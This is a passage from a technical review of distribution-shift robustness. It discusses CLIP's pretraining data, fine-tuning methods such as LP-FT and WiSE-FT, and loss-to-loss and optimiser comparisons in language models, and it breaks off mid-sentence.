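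Ponnock also altered the attention maps directly, with a penalty that made different patches attend to different places. The strongest penalty changed this property by half the gap between the two kinds of student, but had no detectable effect on robustness at equal accuracy. The uncertainty was at least ±2.6 points, so a modest effect is still possible, but the result does not support the idea that a transformer is robust because of how its attention maps look.

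Architecture probably affects accuracy under a single shift beyond what ID accuracy explains, since the reversal between art and clip art is hard to explain otherwise. But the size and direction of this effect vary with the shift, and no architecture has shown a consistent advantage across many shifts at equal ID accuracy.

### Backbones of 2025 and 2026

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. It beat its predecessor, DINOv2, by 10 points on the renditions in ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it was about as accurate as the best networks trained on captioned images. DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in size, training recipe and data, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed to the gains.

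Better backbones also improve object detection under domain shift. *Bridge* (2026) introduces a specialised method for this task and reports average precision on several benchmarks. In four sets of results, switching from DINOv2 to DINOv3 within that method added 2.8 to 6.0 points. The method was still useful with the better backbone, adding 0.6 to 3.9 points to plain DINOv3. On one benchmark, DINOv2 with the method beat DINOv3 without it, 58.2 to 57.7.

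*MLLM-Routed Heterogeneous Ensembles for Robust Cross-Dataset Image Classification* (2026) covers a milder shift, in which the training data contains too much of one dataset and too little of others. ResNets did well on some individual datasets but were more sensitive to the training mix than DINO and CLIP backbones.

In *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025), accuracy varied widely with the pretrained weights even when the architecture stayed the same, and the best weights for one architecture did poorly in another. The task was to sort PACS images from an unseen style into familiar and new classes. A vision transformer listed as ViT-B/16 scored 73.3% when it started from DINO's weights, 87.7% from DINOv2's and 90.1% from CLIP's. A ResNet-50 scored 25.4% with CLIP's weights and 55.0% with ordinary ImageNet weights.

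## CLIP and the role of pretraining data

CLIP's weights gave the vision transformer its best score in that last comparison. CLIP is also the best-known example of a model far above the trend line, and researchers have spent several years working out why.

OpenAI released it in 2021, after training it on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), and the other turns a piece of text t into a list g(t) of the same length. As OpenAI's *CLIP* explains, the training task is to pick out the text that belongs to an image from 32,768 candidates. This is a contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. The measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

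similarity(x, t) = f(x)·g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

To use CLIP as a classifier, a team writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a horse", and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

### Far above the ImageNet line

*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that one CLIP network correctly classified 68.3% of ImageNet's test images without training on ImageNet. At that accuracy, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 55.6% on the remade ImageNet test set, but CLIP scored 61.9%. The gap was far bigger on ImageNet-Sketch, where CLIP scored 48.3%. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues estimate in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) that the line for ImageNet-trained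 models predicts roughly 14% there. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, CLIP scored 77.6%, more than twice the 36.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for a ResNet-50.

OpenAI suspected that ordinary classifiers do badly on new data because they fit the peculiarities of one benchmark. To test this, it trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven datasets that measure robustness to domain shift did not improve.

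Some models were above the line before CLIP. Taori and colleagues had found that the main exceptions among accurate ImageNet models were trained on much more data, although not every model trained on more data was an exception. CLIP's advantage also does not extend to every kind of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that, outside natural distribution shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models.

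### Language or data

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in so many ways that we cannot tell from its scores alone what makes it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the sentences used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

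They ruled out the number of images because Taori et al. and Miller et al. had found that training on fewer images changes accuracy but not effective robustness.

To test the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo site Flickr, so they built ImageNet-Captions by recovering the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. The text mentions the image's class in 94% of cases. They then trained a ResNet-50 twice on the same images, once with CLIP's method and the captions, and once as an ordinary classifier. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend lines, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

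This control is well designed, but the caption-trained model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and a benefit of language could be hard to detect at such low accuracies. Fang and colleagues also trained a CLIP model on all of ImageNet, using captions of the form "a photo of a" plus the class name. It reached 76.6% on ImageNet and behaved like an ordinary classifier under shift, but those captions contain no more information than the labels.

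Conversely, a second experiment removed the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on it are robust. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the images alone to match differently altered copies of the same picture, and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

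The remaining two candidates, the wording of the test sentences and contrastive training, did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variations of the test sentences, including some padded with random words. Some variations increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, just as mixing in random guesses would. Models trained on ImageNet's images with several contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness.

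The remaining explanation was the distribution of the training images. There is also direct evidence for it, since switching from ImageNet to YFCC raised effective robustness with or without captions. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that CLIP models trained on any of several web collections were robust, while those trained on ImageNet-Captions were not. DINOv3 was trained without captions, and its accuracy on renditions and sketches is further evidence that a model does not need language to be robust. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let researchers use hundreds of millions of varied images that nobody has labelled.

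Fang and colleagues credit CLIP's robustness to domain shift to the greater diversity of its web images. However, their experiments compare whole datasets and do not measure diversity, so another difference between the datasets could be responsible. An obvious candidate is the presence of sketches among the web images.

### Which test set counts as in-distribution

Researchers usually measure CLIP's effective robustness with ImageNet as the ID test set, although CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy therefore understates how well it does on data like its training data, and the line predicts too low an accuracy for CLIP on other test sets.

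Shi, Carlini and colleagues correct for this in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* by using one ID test set for each training distribution. If a and b are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, they predict its OOD accuracy from

logit(OOD accuracy) ≈ w₁ logit(a) + w₂ logit(b) + c

which replaces the line with a plane. They first tried it on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture of the two. With CIFAR-10 as the only ID test set, the ImageNet models were on average 3.9 points above the prediction on CIFAR-10.2. With both test sets, they were 0.6 points above it, and R² rose from 0.981 to 0.996. When they applied the method to CLIP-like models, the surprising gains in effective robustness shrank there too.

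The correction changes the explanation more than the practical conclusion, because CLIP still gets 48.3% on sketches regardless of the baseline subtracted. It also assumes that the two training distributions are much closer to each other than to the OOD test set, which is doubtful for sketches. Web collections include many drawings, so an ID test set taken from one of them may partly measure how well a model recognises drawings.

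### When a fine-tuned backbone leaves the line

Most teams fine-tune a backbone instead of using it zero-shot, and the effect of the pretraining data then depends on the task. Miller and colleagues compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, pretraining raised both ID and OOD accuracy, and the pretrained models stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, the pretrained models formed a separate line.

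Miller and colleagues conjecture that viewpoint explains the difference, but they did not test this. Each wildlife camera photographs one scene from one angle, whereas ImageNet shows animals from many angles, so pretraining on it could help at a new camera. Satellite images are all taken from directly above, so a network would gain little from learning to cope with other viewpoints.

Networks not trained on the task's own images also departed from the usual trend. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet classifiers to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, the models formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets than the ordinary line. Two CLIP models were only slightly above the ordinary line and below the ImageNet classifiers' line. Some of the usual drop therefore comes from fitting the ID training set, and a model can avoid that part without training on captions.

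### Generalisation or prior exposure

CLIP's score on sketches would be less impressive if its training data contained the same sketches. OpenAI has not released that data, but models trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset of similar size, are comparable. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. A model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match in its training data, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate.

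To find out how much this mattered, they removed images from LAION and trained CLIP again. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest image in ImageNet's training set. Removing 8.3 million of about 200 million images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure for the renditions in ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Since the ImageNet line predicts about 14% on the sketches, close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

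But the procedure doesn't remove a whole domain. For a test image of a sketched dog, it deletes similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats, cars and guitars, from which a network can still learn what drawings look like. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and said that removing a whole domain would require a reliable way to recognise it.

A year later, several of the same researchers built one. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) labelled 19,000 random LAION images as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous. It used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest of the collection, with thresholds set for 98% precision. At least 7.9% of LAION consisted of renditions. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the earlier experiment's pruned training set, or more than 11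 million images, so the pruning had left most of them in place.

They then trained the same CLIP architecture on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
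| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 13 million photographs lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one percentage point and raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points. On most rendition test sets, models trained only on photographs were about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. This ratio stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

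Most of CLIP's apparent generalisation to renditions therefore comes from having seen renditions in training. On natural shifts (ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the remade ImageNet test set), the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION, so drawings in the training data can't explain robustness on these test sets. More varied photographs might, but the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of resemblance to the test sets.

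These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that only ID accuracy matters. Two networks with the same architecture, trained by the same method on the same number of images, were almost equally accurate on photographs, but one was more than twice as accurate on renditions. One could reasonably defend the claim by arguing that renditions are no longer OOD for that network, but by the same reasoning CLIP's accuracy on sketches is not OOD accuracy either.

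The same ambiguity affects DomainBed. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends self-supervised weights, which reduce the leakage but don't remove it, since the unlabelled web images used for pretraining may still include millions of sketches.

Prior exposure to drawings benefits the team with the sketch classifier, so a backbone trained on many of them is a sensible choice. But the team would be mistaken to take a high score on sketches as evidence that the classifier will also work on images that are rare on the web. OpenAI gives the example of handwritten digits, on which zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, compared with 99.75% for people.

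### Images that CLIP had not learned well

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) argues that having similar images in the pretraining data matters less than how well the model learned them. Its measure of learning is alignment, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and the sentence for its correct class before any fine-tuning. Alignment was much better than similarity to the nearest pretraining image at predicting which images a fine-tuned model would classify correctly.

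They divided the images in five DomainBed datasets at an alignment threshold of 0.21. They left out images below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained text related to the class. They then fine-tuned a CLIP model trained on LAION with various methods and tested it on held-out domains. CLIPood and MIRO are specialised methods that keep the fine-tuned network close to the original one. The last row is for a network that was also trained on images from the test domain.

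| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Every method did much worse on the poorly aligned images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods rely on features the backbone learned in pretraining and add few new ones that carry over to other domains.

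The split exaggerates this somewhat. Poorly aligned images are harder in general, often because the object is small, and even the network that trained on the test domain lost 15 points on them. The averages are also strongly affected by one dataset, the wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita, where CLIPood scored 19.9% on the poorly aligned images, against 83.2% for the network that had trained on the test domain. Over the other four datasets, CLIPood was 0.4 points behind that network on well-aligned images and 7.6 points behind on poorly aligned ones. That still supports the conclusion, but the weakness is much milder than in the overall averages.

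PACS is a poor test of domain generalisation for a backbone like this. Without any fine-tuning, the model scored 97.0% on it, close to the 97.2% scored by the network trained on all four styles. Fine-tuning with ERM on three styles reduced accuracy on the fourth to 85.2%.

### How fine-tuning can lower OOD accuracy

Similar drops occur on datasets other than PACS. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared two ways to adapt a pretrained network. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new final layer (the head). Averaged over ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy than linear probing (85% vs. 83%) but lower OOD accuracy (59% vs. 66%).

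Their explanation is that fine-tuning distorts the pretrained features. The new head starts with random or zero weights, so its first predictions are poor, and training corrects them by changing the head and the features together. The features change only along directions in which the training data varies. In a network with linear layers, the update to the feature weights is a combination of the training inputs, so it doesn't affect directions at right angles to all of them. The head then adapts to features that have changed for the training domains but not for the new one.

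A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and the network computes

v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where v is the head and b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained features. Pretraining has set both features to 1, which is ideal, and v starts at 0. In the training data, x₂ is always 0.

Linear probing raises v to 1, and the network is then right for every input. Full fine-tuning raises both v and b₁ until their product is 1, which with very small steps happens when v is about 0.79 and b₁ is about 1.27. b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is zero throughout training, so the gradient for b₂ is zero too. This network also makes no errors on the training data, but for a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it gives 0.79 instead of 1. Stopping early would not help, since v is smaller at every earlier step.

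In the example, if v starts at 1, the training error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the head first and then fine-tune the whole network, a procedure they call LP-FT. It beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on ID data and 10 points on OOD data. As the theory predicts, it also changed the features less, by a factor of 10 to 100.

The theory assumes good pretrained features and a large shift. When Kumar and colleagues used weaker pretrained features, or a mild shift such as a remade CIFAR-10 test set, full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing on OOD data as well. LP-FT is also less reliable than their averages suggest. In the DomainBed tests by Teterwak and colleagues, it averaged 66.3%, less than a point above ERM and five points below the model with no fine-tuning. These tests used each method's recommended hyperparameters without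 retuning them, so poor settings may explain some of that loss.

Switching from linear probing to full fine-tuning, with the same backbone and training data, raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. This is direct evidence against the claim that whatever improves ID accuracy also improves OOD accuracy. A team that compared the two methods on held-out photographs, paintings and cartoons might well choose the one that does worse on sketches.

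### Averaging the weights before and after

Another remedy, WiSE-FT, leaves the fine-tuning as it is and partly undoes it afterwards. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the method, which averages the zero-shot weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here α ranges from 0, which gives the original CLIP, to 1, which gives the fine-tuned model. If a weight is 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 afterwards, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.25. The result is a single network of the usual size, so running it takes no extra compute.

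The weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks can be averaged directly, unlike those of the separately trained AdamW and Muon models, because fine-tuning started from the zero-shot network. Accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. WiSE-FT improved accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. Choosing the mixing weight α with labelled data from the new domain would be oracle selection.

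The DomainBed results of Teterwak and colleagues support weight averaging more broadly. CLIPood, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights and also constrains the network's outputs, beat ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) by 12.6 points. A method that only averages weights over the course of fine-tuning beat it by 8.1 points. However, ordinary fine-tuning was 6 points less accurate than the zero-shot model, so the two methods improved on the zero-shot model by only 6.6 and 2.1 points.

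*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models, where there is a similar trade-off. As a model is fine-tuned on reasoning problems, its first attempt is more often right, but its answers become less varied, so further attempts help less. The paper averages weights from early and late in fine-tuning to combine variety with first-attempt accuracy. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the averaged model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. Reinforcement learning that started from it also reached higher first-attempt accuracy with less data. These results show that averaging carries over to language models, but not that it protects them against domain shift, because the experiments measure variety more than accuracy in a new domain.

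## Language models: the relation between losses

Most of CLIP's lead on sketches came from its training data. Several groups have looked for a similar effect in language models, which learn mainly from web text, and found that data again matters more than architecture or training settings. Much of their evidence is in losses rather than accuracies, and in-distribution text is harder to separate from out-of-distribution text than photographs are from sketches.

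### Why researchers compare losses

A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss on the token that does come next is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.61. The loss on a dataset is the average over its tokens.

A model's loss can improve while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 15%, and training raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 10%. The model still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy on the question stays at zero, but its loss on the correct answer falls from 3.91 to 2.30. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained a model that never beat chance on a set of difficult science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers followed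 a smooth curve.

However, this loss does not measure how probability is divided among the wrong answers. If the tempting wrong answer rose from 15% to 80% at the same time, the loss on the correct answer would improve just as much, even though the model would give the wrong answer far more probability than before. A lower loss on a task usually, but not always, comes with more correct answers.

### What counts as in-distribution text

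The team with the sketch classifier knows that its training set contains no sketches, but a team that uses a web-trained language model rarely knows for certain what the training data lacks. Web text includes news, contracts, program code and exam questions, and sometimes the test that researchers want to use to evaluate the model. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built a benchmark of shifted datasets but warned that nobody could tell which of them were out-of-distribution for large pretrained models. The only shift they considered certain was time, since a model cannot have trained on text written after its developers collected the data.

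Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared each model's losses on held-out text from several general collections and on a range of question-answering tasks. They had no natural pairs of ID and OOD test sets either. The nearest equivalent of an ID test set is held-out text from a model's own training collection. The other test sets are OOD only in the sense that they come from a different source.

### A curve with a floor at each end

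Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six collections of text and code and found that a shifted power law links one loss to another. For a single model measured on two datasets, x and y, it is

L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where

- L_x and L_y are the model's losses on the two datasets;
- E_x and E_y are the lowest losses on x and y that an infinitely large model could reach with unlimited data from the same training collection;
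- K sets the scale of the curve;
- κ (kappa) sets its shape.

All four constants depend on the training collection. To estimate the two floors, the researchers first fit each loss as a function of the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

Here A, B, α and β are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the floor E. The researchers fix both floors, then fit K and κ.

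If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line, as in accuracy on the line. If κ is above 1, equal improvements on x bring smaller and smaller improvements on y, and if it is below 1, they bring larger and larger ones. Suppose K is 1 and a model's loss on x falls from 1.0 above its floor to 0.5 and then 0.25. When κ is 1.5, the distance on y falls from 1.0 to 0.35 and then 0.13, which is about 1.3 units for each unit of improvement on x in the first step and 0.9 in the second. When κ is 0.5, the distance on y falls from 1.0 to 0.71 and then 0.50, which is about 0.6 units for each unit on x in the first step and 0.8 in the second.

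Many of the curves relating losses between general collections were close to straight. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found diminishing returns from FineWeb, a collection of web pages with little code, to a collection containing only code. They often found increasing returns on question-answering tasks, perhaps because such questions resemble rare text that models learn late in training. Six larger models, trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest in the main set, generally fell close to the predicted curves.

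A model's floor on a new dataset could be well above the floor of a model trained on that dataset directly, even when the two datasets looked alike. More training or a larger network moves a model along the curve towards its floor, but lowering the floor takes different data. The floor estimates are the weakest part of the method, because no model reaches its floor and researchers have to extrapolate to it.

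### Which choices move the curve

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied both. They trained their own models, with 59 million to 420 million weights, and added public models with up to 20 billion, giving more than 6,000 checkpoints in total. The models included transformers from the Llama and GPT families and models based on Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far.

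For each choice, the researchers tested whether the changed models fell on the old curve or formed a new one, the same test that Miller and colleagues applied to image classifiers. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer tokens makes each token harder to predict, so the researchers compared tokenizers by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text, which gives bits per byte.

The last column below gives the area between the baseline curve and the new one, over a range two bits per byte wide.

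| Changed factor | Settings compared | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | 0.22 |
| Architecture | Llama, Mamba | 0.02 |
| Number of weights | Different depths and widths | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | Learning rate, schedule, weight decay | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | 0.01 |

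FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 contains general web text, and The Pile is a mixture that includes papers, books and code. Dividing the areas by two gives an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte for the data and about 0.01 for the other factors. If a token averages four bytes, these gaps correspond to differences of 36% and about 3% in the typical probability of the correct token.

Part of the effect of the training data comes from how the researchers plotted the losses. They put loss on FineWeb-Edu on the horizontal axis for every model, but this is ID loss only for models trained on FineWeb-Edu. Measuring CLIP's effective robustness with ImageNet as the ID test set has the same problem. The researchers reached the same conclusion with C4 on the axis, but C4 also favours models trained on it.

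The next table shows losses for individual models of about 420 million weights after roughly 8 billion training tokens. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects. The last column averages five tasks.

| Training data | Architecture | Own held-out data | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
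| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 6.07 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 5.96 | 4.46 | 4.68 |

Mamba and Llama had equal ID losses on each collection, and their average task losses differed by at most 0.16. Training Llama on C4 instead of FineWeb-Edu raised its average task loss by 0.74 and its loss on MMLU by more than 3. Lower ID loss did not predict better task performance across collections, since the models trained on The Pile had the lowest loss on their own data but did worse on the tasks than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

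Architecture still made some difference on individual datasets. When trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba had a loss on ARC-Easy 0.46 lower than Llama's at the same ID loss, although Llama did slightly better on ARC-Easy when the models were trained on either of the other two collections. The difference was more consistent on text from The Pile. Llama and Mamba were compared at two sizes on each of the two training collections other than The Pile, and in all four pairs Llama's loss on The Pile was 0.08 to 0.17 lower, while the ID losses differed by at most 0.02. The claim that architecture has little influence therefore applies to averages, much as it did for image backbones.

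A group of public 1.7-billion-weight models deviated noticeably from the usual curves, possibly because they use the same matrix to encode tokens and to predict them. Removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve slightly. Checkpoints from early in training, which had high losses, fitted less well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite earlier work in which growing a network layer by layer during training changed the relation between its ID loss and its accuracy on tasks.

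The optimiser result covers only models trained with AdamW under different settings. The researchers left out runs with plain Adam because these generally failed to converge, and they had no models trained with SGD or Muon. The main comparisons between training collections rest on small models, because nearly all the public models above 1.7 billion weights were trained on versions of The Pile.

### Six optimisers compared token by token

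Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, supply the missing comparison of optimisers. They also look below the average loss, at individual tokens. Let L(θ, d) be the loss of a model with weights θ on a token d in its context. Relative generalisation invariance holds between two models, θ and θ′, if for every pair of tokens d and d′

L(θ, d) − L(θ, d′) = L(θ′, d) − L(θ′, d′)

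An equivalent statement is that the two models' losses differ by the same constant on every token.

Suppose a model trained with Adam has a loss of 0.50 on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and a loss of 6.00 on an unusual surname in a news story. Under invariance, the difference of 5.50 stays the same for a model trained with Muon, so if that model has a loss of 0.43 on "Paris", its loss on the surname must be 5.93. Muon would then have raised both probabilities by about 7% in relative terms, from 60.7% to 65.1% for "Paris" and from 0.25% to 0.27% for the surname.

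Exact invariance is impossible in practice unless the constant is zero. If Adam's model gave a token a probability of 97%, its loss on that token would be 0.03, and a reduction of 0.07 would make the loss negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore test whether invariance holds approximately.

The researchers trained a GPT-style model with 124 million weights on FineWeb, using Adam, Adam-mini, Lion, Muon, Soap and Scion. Adam, Adam-mini and Lion adjust each weight separately, while Muon, Soap and Scion use the matrix structure of a layer. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser. They then split about 21 million tokens of held-out FineWeb text into small batches and compared the models' losses on each batch.

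After 10,000 steps, the losses of the models trained with Adam (x) and Muon (y) fitted the line y = x − 0.07. The slope of 1 means that Muon's loss was lower by about the same amount on easy and difficult text. The size of the difference is less certain, because an appendix gives an average of 0.040 at the same step. The average difference had been 0.275 after 1,000 steps and 0.138 after 2,000.

The main measure of agreement is the concordance correlation coefficient. After subtracting each model's average loss, it is

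2 × covariance / (variance of the first model's losses + variance of the second's)

This coefficient is 1 only if the two models' losses differ by a constant, whereas an ordinary correlation can be 1 even if one model's losses vary twice as much as the other's. After 2,000 steps, the coefficient was above 0.95 between Adam and each of the other five optimisers, even in the worst of ten random seeds. Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they changed the learning rate, momentum, warm-up or weight decay, and when they compared single tokens. They tried only Adam and Muon at larger scale, where approximate invariance also held for models with 700 million and 4.5 billion weights.

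Moderate changes of architecture had little effect either. The models still agreed on which tokens were difficult when the researchers varied the attention mechanism, the activation function or the starting weights, or halved the width from 768 to 384. Models of widths 768 and 64 no longer agreed, so a sufficiently small network does differ from a large one in this respect.

The Muon and Adam models had substantially different weights even when matched at a loss of about 3.59. The cosine similarity between their weights had fallen to 0.38, from 1 at their shared starting point. This fits the earlier finding that models trained with AdamW and Muon can have very different weight matrices at almost the same loss.

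### How strong the invariance is

A simple explanation is that some text is harder for every model to predict. A surname is less predictable than the word after "United States of", whatever the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation because a model trained on any single token can reduce its loss there to about 0.001. But memorising one token is weak evidence of how predictable that token is for a model that also has to predict all the others. Their measurements also suggest that the loss depends mostly on the text, since the loss changed about 50 times as much from one training batch to the next as from a single update of the weights.

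If much of the agreement between models comes from the text, the threshold for agreement has to be strict. A second measure in the study compares the variance of the gap between two models with the variance of their losses, and the researchers accept a ratio below 5%. If the losses of different batches have a standard deviation of 0.3, a ratio of 5% would allow the gap a standard deviation of 0.067, about the size of Muon's whole lead. Two optimisers could therefore pass this test even if one brought no benefit over the other on some kinds of text.

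Difficulty alone cannot explain the effect of changing the training data. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained on FineWeb with models trained on C4, research papers from arXiv or program code. With C4, agreement rose and then declined. With papers or code, it never reached 0.95, even when both models used Adam. So models with the same architecture and optimiser but different data differed more in their relative losses than models with the same data but different optimisers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same ranking of factors with average losses.

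### When the test text moves away from the training text

Zhang and colleagues then trained all models on FineWeb and varied the test text. Agreement between models with different optimisers and attention mechanisms remained high on C4. It was lower on arXiv papers and code, though it generally rose during training. The models showed no clear agreement on sequences of random tokens.

The result for random tokens is hard to interpret because batches of random tokens are all about equally difficult, so there is little real variation on which the models' losses could agree. The results for papers and code are more informative. They suggest that an optimiser's benefit is fairly even across text like the training data and less even across unfamiliar text. Two models with the same FineWeb loss may therefore differ on particular kinds of code, and a team that plans to use one of them on such code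 cannot choose between them by ID loss.

A better optimiser can still help where agreement is weaker, because the concordance coefficient subtracts each model's average loss on each test set before comparing the models. Muon's average loss could be 0.07 lower than Adam's on FineWeb and 0.02 higher on code, with a coefficient of 1 on both. To find out whether the gain carries over, researchers also have to compare average losses on the new text. When they did this on text with artificial typing errors, Muon kept its lead over Adam.

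### Fine-tuned models

The models discussed so far were tested after pretraining, without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes the question more like the one about image classifiers, because the fine-tuning set provides a definite ID distribution. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) evaluated more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion weights. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the ID dataset and 15 other question-answering datasets as OOD tests. They measured F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

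Models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD fell close to one trend, regardless of architecture. Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, size had no strong relation to effective robustness. Updating only a small part of the network did not move models off the trend, and neither did two training methods designed for robustness. In this group, OOD performance depended almost entirely on ID performance. However, the architectures were pretrained on different data, so the study did not fully isolate the effect of architecture.

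Models that had not been fine-tuned were clearly above the trend, whether they were given no examples or a few in the prompt. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model prompted with examples by more than ten points on SQuAD but had about the same average score on the other datasets. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on more examples, from 16 to 1,024, performance on SQuAD rose and effective robustness fell. CLIP behaved similarly when fine-tuned on ImageNet.

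The average over 15 datasets hides some differences between them. On new Wikipedia passages, models did almost as well as on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, progress on SQuAD brought little improvement, and most models without fine-tuning lost their advantage. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly only after they passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD.

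Yuan and colleagues found still more variety in BOSS, their benchmark of five tasks with one ID and three OOD datasets each. They varied model size, training time, the number of training examples and the share of weights that fine-tuning could change, and plotted the results:

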